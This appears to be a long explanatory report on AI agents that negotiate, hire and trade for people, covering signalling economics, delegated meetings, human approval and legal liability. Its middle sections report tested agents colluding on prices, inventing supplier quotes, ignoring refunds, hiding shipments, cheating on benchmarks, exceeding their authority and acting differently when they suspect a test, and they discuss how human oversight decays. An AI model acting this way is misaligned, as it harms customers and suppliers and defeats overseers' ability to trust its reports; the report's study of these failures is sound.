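Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that users bring to a platform and agents that the platform lends them. They call the second kind "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes that bowling alleys hand out. A shopper's own agent can compare several shops and keep her information private. A shop's agent is easier to use and has better information about the stock, but it may steer her towards the products that earn the shop most. It could also learn the most she would pay, which would let the shop charge her almost that much.

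Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated what happens when two people can trade only through a broker who wants to maximise profit. With values between 0 and 100, the broker arranges a sale only if the buyer's value is at least 50 above the seller's. The buyer at 100 and the seller at 60 would no longer trade, even though both could gain. Overall, the buyer, seller and broker together get half of the possible gain, compared with 84% under the best rule without a broker. Competition may stop a real platform from going this far, but the calculation shows why a platform that controls both agents might block good trades.

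Krier expects competition to solve most of this, because users will abandon disloyal agents if switching is easy. But users would first have to notice the disloyalty, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly seemed unaware of their disadvantage. Users also need shops to accept their agents. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, report that platforms already try to keep outside agents away through lawsuits, terms of service and technical rules. Platforms have some reason to object, since they pay to collect and check the information these agents use, but they also benefit if customers can use only the shop's own agent.

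Even a user's own agent may not act in the user's interest. Shahidi and colleagues think companies may offer agents for free and earn money from advertising, as search engines do. An agent funded this way could work for its user at every shop and still favour the sellers that pay for advertising.

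## Which interactions lose their point when both sides send an agent?

A loyal agent that bargains well can still leave its owner without something she wanted. Suppose two founders are considering merging their companies, and in one morning their agents draft a fair contract that neither founder would change. Three weeks of talks between the founders might have produced the same contract, but each would also have seen how the other behaves when a forecast turns out to be wrong, which they need to know before they run a company together.

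The argument against delegating such talks runs as follows:

1. People hold some interactions partly for the effect on those who take part. They may learn something, come to trust each other or feel bound by the result.
2. Someone who sends an agent doesn't take part, so the interaction doesn't have this effect on her.
3. If both sides send agents, they therefore get the output, such as a contract or a decision, without the effect they wanted.

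The first premise is false of many interactions. A company ordering printer paper only wants the paper, and where only the output matters, the argument gives no reason to keep people involved. The second premise can be disputed, because an agent can report what it learned. If it reports that the other side is short of cash, the owner can know this almost as well as if she had heard it herself. It is harder to see how an agent could pass on trust in someone she has never met, or commitment to a decision she has never thought about.

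A simple test is whether both sides would be satisfied if the output arrived by post without anyone meeting. If so, they can send agents.

| Interaction | Output | What people may want besides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Routine purchasing | An order at an agreed price | Usually nothing |
| Staff meeting | A list of tasks | To hear worries that nobody would write down |
| Job interview | A record of answers | To judge the applicant, and for her to judge the boss |
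| Investor pitch | A business plan and terms | To see how the founder handles hard questions |
| Partnership talks | A contract | To find out whether the partners can trust each other |
| Board meeting | A resolution | Directors who understand the decision and stand by it |

Whether an interaction loses its point depends on more than its type. A staff meeting in which eight people read out their progress can still serve its purpose if agents exchange the updates. Even a purchase can lose something when agents handle it, since a carmaker with a single supplier for a vital part may want to know whom to call when that supplier's factory floods. But most purchasing is simpler. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart's AI negotiators handle more supplier contracts than its staff could negotiate individually, and few people on either side probably miss the conversation.

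### When applying costs almost nothing

An employer usually reads a cover letter to learn about the person who wrote it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when she can do this through a costly signal, an act that people believe because it would be too costly for those who lack the quality it shows. The signal has to be less costly for able people than for others. Otherwise, everyone makes the same choice and the employer can't tell them apart.

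Suppose an employer offers applicants something worth 2 to them. Applying takes effort equivalent to 1 for able people, because they know the subject and write quickly, and 3 for everyone else. Able people gain 1 by applying and others would lose 1, so only able people apply. If AI cuts the effort to 0.1 for both groups, everyone gains 1.9 by applying, so everyone applies and the employer learns nothing about ability from an application. She will also stop offering 2, since she offered it in the belief that applicants were able.

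She could respond by asking for more material. Suppose AI leaves a small difference, so that an application costs able people 0.1 and others 0.11. If she demands 19 times as much, applying costs others 2.09 and they stay away. Able people still apply, but they spend 1.9 and keep 0.1, whereas before AI they kept 1. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows in a fuller model that AI can do this kind of harm, where employers still identify the able applicants but the extra effort outweighs what AI saves.

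But losing a signal can leave everyone better off, as in Spence's own example. Able workers produce 2, others produce 1, and education costs able workers half as much as it costs others. If half of all workers are able and employers can't tell who they are, everyone earns 1.5. If education serves as the signal, the others earn only 1. Able workers earn 2, but they must spend more than 0.5 on education to set themselves apart, which leaves them with less than 1.5 too.

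### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Much of the best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between 2021 and mid-2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score how closely each application fitted the job description. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application produced a better-fitting one. Tailoring an application one standard deviation better helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. By mid-2024 this advantage had fallen to about $15, and a well-tailored application no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 after.

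Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, and able workers lost the most. Employers were about as well off as before, because a 5% fall in wages made up for hiring less able people.

Employers on the site did adapt. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that writes a tailored application. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site, rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs over the next five months.

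That is reassuring, but reputation may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the other information employers could see about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Newcomers also have no reputation. Both studies use the same website, where jobs are small and employers rarely meet the people they hire, so the results may not apply to permanent jobs.

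AI can also make applications more informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 343 people wrote cover letters or start-up pitches. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Evaluators with experience of hiring or investing then judged which writers were experts. ChatGPT increased their errors by 4% to 9%, because it helped non-experts slightly more than experts. But it made the evaluators more accurate when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to get more out of ChatGPT. So a signal loses its value only if AI narrows the gap between strong and weak applicants, which depends on who is applying.

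### Replacing a lost signal

An employer can switch to evidence that is harder to fake. When writers could use ChatGPT, the evaluators in the 2023 experiment became 6% to 9% more interested in costlier checks, such as a background investigation. A supervised work trial again separates able applicants from others if it takes the able ones 1 unit of effort and the others 3, as the application once did, and if no agent can do the trial for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a subtler method, in which applicants choose whether an AI or a human evaluates them. Strong and weak applicants choose differently, so their choice is also evidence of their ability.

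New signals answer the argument wherever the old signal was only a way to find something out, but they can take applicants much more time. Before ChatGPT, the average application on Freelancer.com took about a minute and a half. If all 63 applicants for a job instead did a one-hour trial, they would spend 63 hours competing for at most $250. Employers therefore need a low-effort way to choose whom to test. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites work by Ashlagi and colleagues, who show that a fairly inexpensive assessment partway through can restore applicants' chances of proper screening. Vaccari adds that more testing can leave employers knowing less, because AI vendors may respond by selling to weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

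### Interviews with one agent or two

An interview can still serve its purpose when only the employer sends an agent, because the employer can still learn about the applicant, who is there in person or on the call. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI. However, about 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and recruiters needed twice as long to review the notes.

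Applicants may soon send agents too. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes how they might do so for the first interview, which recruiters now spend checking facts on résumés. If the interview is only for checking facts, sending an AI twin does no harm, because it can confirm dates as well as the applicant can. But if the twin also attends a later interview about how the applicant solves problems, the employer would mostly learn how well the twin solves them.

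Software on both sides can also introduce new errors. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is unrelated to the candidate's quality. An applicant's chances could then depend on which model she used.

### An AI version of the boss

Job applicants and employers are usually strangers, but a chief executive and staff have to work together for years. Jeremy Allaire, who heads the digital-currency company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, public writing and internal messages. He let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it because he can't meet them all, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Most of them probably wouldn't have talked to him otherwise, so the AI did not replace a meeting that had a purpose.

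Staff may still value a message less if they think a bot wrote it. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) describes an experiment with a chatbot trained on the messages of Wade Foster, who heads the software company Zapier. Employees tried to tell the bot's answers to their questions from Foster's, and were right 59% of the time, a little better than guessing. They also rated answers as less helpful when they believed the bot had written them, even if Foster had.

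Believing that a bot wrote an answer may have lowered employees' ratings, but employees may instead have assumed that a bot wrote the answers they found unhelpful. So the researchers showed a general audience answers from chief executives and from an AI that imitated them, each labeled with a source. People rated answers labeled as AI-written less helpful, regardless of who wrote them. A message's value to staff therefore seems to depend partly on whether they believe the boss wrote it.

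Most employees would struggle to notice if a chief executive used AI to write messages without telling them. But if they found out, they might suspect every later message, as Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025) warns. Choudhury recommends telling staff about the AI and using it for impersonal messages, such as questions about pricing. Foster suggests that an employee with an awkward problem could ask his bot what he would think, without the risk of catching him in a bad mood after an earlier meeting. He would add a disclaimer that the bot's answers are not his instructions. The bot also imitated him imperfectly, and he sometimes read an answer and thought "I kind of disagree".

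Some executives' AI doubles also attend meetings, according to The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026). If every employee sent one too, the doubles could still produce a list of tasks, but the boss would have no chance to notice an engineer going quiet whenever somebody mentions the launch date.

Negotiations between people also affect how they get on afterwards. A 2009 study by Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff followed people who had negotiated job offers. A year later, those who had felt good about the negotiation were more satisfied with their jobs and less inclined to leave, while the terms they had won made no apparent difference. The negotiation itself may not have caused this, since employers who are pleasant to negotiate with may also be pleasant to work for. But a new employee whose agent negotiated for her would have missed an early chance to learn what her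 employer is like.

### Decisions that people have to stand by

Suppose five directors each send an agent to a board meeting. The agents debate for a few seconds and approve a new factory, assuming the firm's largest customer will renew its contract. Eight months later, the customer hesitates to renew. A director who had argued about the factory would probably remember the assumption and ask the board to reconsider, but one who received only the resolution may not know the plan depended on that customer.

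The agents could have listed the assumption in the minutes, so good records can solve part of this problem if directors read them. Directors' commitment to a decision is harder to get from a document. Kim and Mauborgne (1993) studied the heads of multinational companies' foreign subsidiaries. Managers who thought headquarters had made its strategy fairly, for example by letting them challenge it and explaining the outcome, were more committed to the strategy and more likely to carry it out. Those managers had argued for themselves, whereas a director whose agent objected on her behalf might feel either that the board had heard her or that she had never been asked.

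Foster's rule for anything he writes with AI is "I must stand by everything in the message". A director who applied the same rule to a decision that agents had drafted would have to read it, understand the reasons and be free to refuse. That is step two on the scale of delegation, where a person approves each action, so a board can't preserve its consent this way and also delegate fully.

### Lawyers, brokers and ambassadors

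People have sent others to speak for them for centuries, and a house sale doesn't lose its point because two brokers handle it. For a long time, only the rich and famous could afford someone to negotiate everything for them. In *Have Your Agent Call My Agent*, nickansel expects AI to give everyone such a representative, for mortgages and medical bills as well as film contracts. The comparison with human representatives works well here because the client mainly wants good terms. It also works for people who negotiate badly or would lose their temper with the other side.

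But people still handle some interactions themselves. Job candidates attend their own interviews, heads of government meet even though ambassadors prepare the treaties, and founders usually decide whether they like each other before their lawyers write the contract. The history of representation fits the defeated-purpose argument quite well, because people have mostly delegated the parts where the output is what counts.

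A human representative can also build trust in a way that a newly configured agent can't. In 1994 the legal scholars Gilson and Mnookin argued that two clients who don't trust each other can hire lawyers known for cooperating. The lawyers have a reason not to cheat because they want to keep that reputation for future cases. An AI agent could earn a similar reputation if it behaved the same way for every owner, but this is difficult when an owner can rewrite its instructions overnight. A claimant who pays a lawyer £500 an hour also shows that she takes her claim seriously, whereas sending an agent for 50p shows very little.

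### Agents that prepare a meeting

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a case for AI delegates that mostly keeps people involved. It argues that many good deals never happen because human negotiators have too little time. In its design, each person tells a delegate openly what she wants. The delegates negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, and each brings its owner a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs. A delegate asks its owner about anything important that it can't judge.

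Forethought also describes a tool for groups of three to 300 people. It interviews everyone privately, works out where they agree and disagree, and suggests next steps for them to approve or criticise. A meeting where 300 people each spoke for two minutes would take ten hours, so in practice most of them would never speak. The tool could give them more of a say.

For smaller groups, Forethought suggests starting with AI that only prepares meetings, by writing an agenda and picking out what people need to discuss live. The two founders could use their agents this way. Suppose the agents go through 43 clauses of the merger contract, settle 40 and find three on which the founders disagree, including who leaves if the merger goes badly. The founders would probably learn more about each other from an afternoon discussing those three than from a week of arguing about payment dates.

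If agents only prepare for a meeting, people can still learn, build trust or consent themselves. This fails if the meeting becomes a formality. If a board takes ten minutes to approve whatever the agents prepared, it hasn't deliberated, and the agents hold what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Preparation by agents can also make a meeting reveal less about a person. An investor who wants to know how well a founder understands her market learns less from a pitch that an agent has polished, and has to rely on her answers to questions afterwards.

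Forethought itself worries that automated coordination may reward considerate behaviour less than people do. For example, a supplier may work through a weekend to rescue a customer's order, hoping the customer will remember it. If the customer's agent compares only prices next year, the supplier gains nothing from having helped. The customer can tell her agent to take past favours into account, but some may never appear in its records. If the agent handles all her dealings with the supplier, she won't know about them either.

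## What do profit-seeking agents do unsupervised, and does human approval help?

An agent that handles all of its owner's dealings with a supplier can also lie to that supplier without the owner knowing. Andon Labs looks for such conduct in simulated vending businesses, especially in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can email suppliers, customers and each other, and are told to make more money than their rivals. When Claude Mythos Preview was tested, the instructions also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to notes on Anthropic's system card. Ordinary jobs rarely carry such a threat, so the Arena probably brings out more misconduct than they would.

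### Price-fixing

Rival sellers who agree to keep their prices high form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries because it makes customers pay more. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one in the Arena. Four months later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted some of them, and GPT-5.5 accepted none.

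Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in its internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude, so the evidence is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude but doesn't explain the whole difference.

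In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm. Despite its conduct, Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in the Arena.

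Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model noted price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later suggested setting price floors and dividing up products. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. TechRepublic says Opus 5 made a record average of $11,182 in this competition, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as its score for running a vending machine alone.

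Breaking a truce is bad faith towards a rival, but it can lower prices, which may benefit customers. Opus 5 may have broken more truces partly because it made more of them.

Economists have a simple account of when such agreements last. Suppose two machines could make $100 a day between them at a high price, or $50 each. An agent that undercuts slightly takes the whole $100 for one day, after which its rival cuts prices too and both make almost nothing. If a dollar tomorrow is worth *δ* dollars today, keeping the agreement is worth 50/(1 − *δ*), and breaking it is worth 100. The agreement therefore holds if

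*δ* ≥ ½,

or, with *n* sellers, if *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Ten sellers need a *δ* of at least 0.9. What counts is the delay before rivals retaliate. If they need a year to notice and respond, *δ* may be well below 0.9, but agents can change prices within minutes, which brings it close to 1. Fast agents could therefore sustain cartels among more sellers than people can. The Arena, however, ends on a known date, and a threat to retaliate means little in the last week, which may explain some of the broken truces.

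### Collusion without messages

Trading software can reach the same result without exchanging messages. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which several traders know something about an asset's true value. Each trader is a learning algorithm that tries out orders and repeats those that earned the most. Without being told to cooperate, the algorithms learn to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would. This keeps the price from moving against them and raises all their profits, but it also makes the price less informative about the asset's value.

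The algorithms reach this outcome in two ways. Where there is little random trading, they learn to punish each other by trading heavily when the price moves as though somebody else has traded too heavily. In noisier markets, they share a mistake that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity": after an aggressive order happens to lose money early on, an algorithm avoids similar orders, even though they would have made money on average.

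Those algorithms are much simpler than language models and need very long training. But *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents running on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and that innocent-looking changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied real businesses, German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby, and where there were just two stations, only if both had adopted it.

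An owner who read all her agent's emails would find nothing wrong in such a case. Each price would look reasonable by itself.

### Invented quotes and ignored refunds

Lies to suppliers leave a written record. In its September 2026 tests, Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the model could see the true one or its reasoning showed that it had made the figure up. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier but hadn't received. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and said its last distributor had charged the resulting prices "for months", although it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks.

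GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. When Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake, it wrote in its notes a policy of hiding them.

Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, about $109 a game, and still won. The agents could report problems to "management", but every report received the same automatic reply that management might or might not act on it, and management never did.

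| Model | Price agreements | Lies to suppliers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | In 4 of 12 internal runs | None found | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | In 9 of 12 internal runs | Yes | Considered skipping one |
| Claude Opus 5 (summer) | In all 6 Arena games | Yes | $8.54 in 6 games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | None | Yes | Refused |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | None | Yes | – |
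| Grok 4.7 (September) | None | Yes | Refused most |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | – | None | – |

Newer models have not always behaved better than the ones before them. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, a clear improvement on Opus 5, but it kept lying to suppliers. OpenAI's models behaved worse when GPT-6 Sol started to lie. A model can be honest and still perform well. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", but GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more money in the solo test than any other model in the table.

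The problem extends beyond vending machines. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents experimental cases in which leading models, working as agents, sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

### Vague goals

The agents lied without being told to, and a real business owner's agents could too. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people report die rolls for money, with higher numbers paying more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. About three quarters of those who wrote explicit rules for it, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2", stayed honest. Fewer than one in six chose full honesty when they only set a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

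Setting a goal lets people benefit from a lie without having to ask for one. Luna's instruction at Andon Market, roughly "make a profit", was a goal of this kind. However, the die rolls had small stakes and no identifiable victim, and many owners would behave better towards a supplier they know.

Köbis and colleagues also gave written instructions to cheat to human helpers and to language models. When the instructions called for outright cheating on the die rolls, people complied about 42% of the time and the models about 93%. Most of the models were from 2024, and newer ones might refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a sentence in the user's own instructions that prohibited the specific lie, while general appeals to ethics did little. TechRepublic describes a similar result from a test of AI managers, in which a clear instruction not to coerce subordinates reduced the worst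 behaviour in every model. An owner should therefore write "never state a competing price that you have not received" rather than "be honest". She would lose only the better prices that lying might have won.

### Do the agents think it is only a game?

The models may have misbehaved only because they recognized the setting as a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If that was its real reason, it might treat real customers properly.

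But suspicion of being tested can also improve behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the model that recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test, cheated much less on one task when its instructions mentioned a benchmark. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's audits of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can simply subtract the effect of the simulation from Andon's results.

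A model may also be wrong about what is real. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

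These incidents are some evidence against the idea that misconduct stays inside simulations, but they came from tests and internal use at one company, so they don't show how often agents do such things in ordinary businesses. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic advises the model to "behave as if the consequences may be real". This is sensible because a model that wrongly assumes it is in a simulation can harm somebody.

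### Differences between current models

An owner can reduce the risk considerably by choosing the right model. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
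| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Two of Google's models are nearly at opposite ends of the list, so a vendor's name says little about a particular model. Even a low rate adds up. If an agent cheats in a share *q* of its tasks, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Over 100 tasks, that is 55% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 98% for Fable 5.2. Ordinary work presumably tempts agents less often than tests designed to detect cheating do, so the real figures should be lower.

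A model may also score low partly because it is good at recognising bait. On another benchmark, which peralice helps to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Some of Fable's cheating at first looked like a grading error, because the numbers in its descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code. Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an accidental loophole. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 is much better than Opus 5.5 only at avoiding traps it can recognise.

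A related problem is that models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible, and OpenAI's models have improved on this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in tests without the safeguards that customers get, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test, but Gray Swan's result for the later version of Astra also suggests an improvement.

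### When is approval worth its cost?

The usual remedy for all this is to have a person approve what the agent does. Approval takes time, so an owner should reserve it for decisions where

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the agent has made a mistake, *L* is the loss a review would avoid, and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose the agent is about to order $50 of snacks. It gets 4% of such orders wrong, and a wrong order is a total loss. Checking an order takes three minutes of a manager's time, worth $3. That is more than the $2 the check saves on average, so the manager should approve the order without checking it.

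Now suppose the agent wants to buy a company for $5 million. There is a 10% chance that it has missed something, such as a hidden debt, that would cost the owner $2 million. Lawyers and accountants charge $75,000 for a thorough review. The review saves $200,000 on average, so she should pay for it.

The owner rarely knows *p*, least of all for an acquisition, but she only needs to judge whether it is above *c*/*L*, the threshold above which a review is worth its cost. That threshold is 6% for the snacks and 3.75% for the acquisition. Claudius underpriced metal cubes in spring 2025, and its chance of a mistake was very probably above 6%, so its owner should have checked even small orders. Few people would trust a current agent to keep its error rate below 3.75% when buying companies.

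The $50 orders still need some supervision. If the agent places 200 a week and eight are bad, the mistakes cost $400, while checking every order costs $600. But mistakes often share a cause, such as a product that the agent keeps pricing below cost. If spending half an hour on a weekly summary costs $30 and stops five of the bad orders, it prevents $250 in losses. So an owner can often do better by checking the agent's pattern of behaviour than by checking each action.

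The price of an action can also be a poor guide to *L*. Submitting a false tip to the police costs nothing, so a rule requiring approval only for purchases above $500 would have let Haiku submit its tip without approval.

A more serious limitation is that the rule protects only the owner. Suppose two vending agents agree to charge 20 cents more per can. Over 10,000 cans, one owner gains about $2,000 at her customers' expense. Unless she expects a fine or objects to overcharging them, she has no reason to stop the deal. The people in Köbis's experiment who set their machine's goal to profit would presumably have approved its reports too. Human approval can catch the agent's mistakes, but it prevents dishonesty only if the person approving is honest and can recognize the dishonesty. The false claim "my current supplier charges $1.00" in an email looks harmless to anyone who doesn't check the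 invoice. Software that compares such claims with the accounts would probably catch more of these lies than a busy manager.

### How approval becomes a habit

The rule also assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If she catches only a share *d*, the condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

At a *d* of one third, the $75,000 review of the acquisition saves only about $67,000 and isn't worth paying for.

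*d* tends to fall when mistakes are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After pressing "no" a hundred times in a row, people expect another "no" and stop looking sooner. For the same reason, a better agent is harder to supervise. At the miss rates in this study, if an agent's error rate fell from one in two to one in a hundred, far fewer mistakes would get through in total, but each mistake would be about four times as likely to get through.

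False alarms have a similar effect. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. Many were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit carries over to warnings that matter.

Users of Claude Code grant 97% of its requests for permission. They may have acquired the same habit, but a perfectly careful user would also grant 97% if that share of the requests were sensible. Better evidence would be how long users spend on each request, or whether they refuse requests that they should refuse. Airports test screeners this way, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they check. An owner could slip 20 bad orders into her manager's queue. If the manager catches 12, *d* is about 0.6.

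Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code users, has the best figures on how people supervise agents. New users approved the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to 9%, so experienced users were still paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

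Stepping in only when something looks wrong is a reasonable way to supervise programming, where a user can usually undo a bad change. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its developer platform were irreversible. A business takes more actions that can't be undone, such as making a payment or emailing a supplier, and interrupting comes too late for those. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Such questions help when the agent is unsure, but an agent that has decided to lie about a quote has no reason to ask.

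An owner can keep her approvals meaningful by having the agent ask for few of them. She will probably read three requests a day if they are all about contracts or dismissals, but she won't read 300 that are mostly for snacks.

### Rivals that don't wait

Competition may push even an owner who values human approval to drop it. A shop that waits four hours for a manager to confirm each price change loses sales to one whose agent responds in seconds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this pressure could remove people from most important decisions without any AI rebelling or anyone choosing that outcome. Companies now have to take some account of people because they need workers and customers, and governments because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, those reasons weaken. Companies that have replaced their staff may also lobby governments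 to allow more automation, so when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder to keep in others.

Whether competition has this effect depends on who bears the losses from mistakes. Suppose it costs a retailer £200,000 a year in salaries and lost sales to review its agents' decisions. If the reviews prevent £250,000 of the retailer's own losses, it should keep reviewing, and a rival that stops will have higher costs. If the reviews prevent only £150,000 of the retailer's losses but also £300,000 of harm to customers and suppliers, their total benefit exceeds their cost. The retailer would still save £50,000 by dropping them, and it may have to if its rivals do.

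Critics of the argument think the first case is more typical. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be good business. Driverless taxis support their view. After one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company lost its permit, and General Motors later closed the business, while the more cautious Waymo kept growing. But that accident was public. A supplier who lowers a price because of an invented quote may never learn that the quote was fake, so the agent's owner is unlikely to lose business over it.

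Another reply draws on Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If people have loyal agents that are as capable as anyone else's, those agents can copy whatever works for others, so those people should roughly keep their share of wealth and influence. This would protect a shareholder better than someone who lives on wages and has little for an agent to invest. People also can't yet verify that an agent is loyal.

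So far, the pressure to drop human approval is easiest to see in programming, where Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Shopkeepers have little reason to do the same yet. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the Million-Bench test, where Andon Labs allowed no human help, even though it sold nothing and lost an average of $89.

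## Who answers for an agent's decisions in law?

If an AI agent invents a quote and a supplier lowers its price as a result, the supplier cannot sue the agent, because an AI agent is not a legal person. For the same reason, the agent can't own money or make a contract in its own name. The supplier would have to sue the company that uses the agent, the people who direct that company, or the developer of the model.

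### Human directors

Many of the largest American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a corporation or directs those who do. As of August 2026, the law still required each director to be "a natural person", meaning a human. The board may delegate almost all its authority to committees, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* explains, but only directors can sit on them, so an AI agent cannot.

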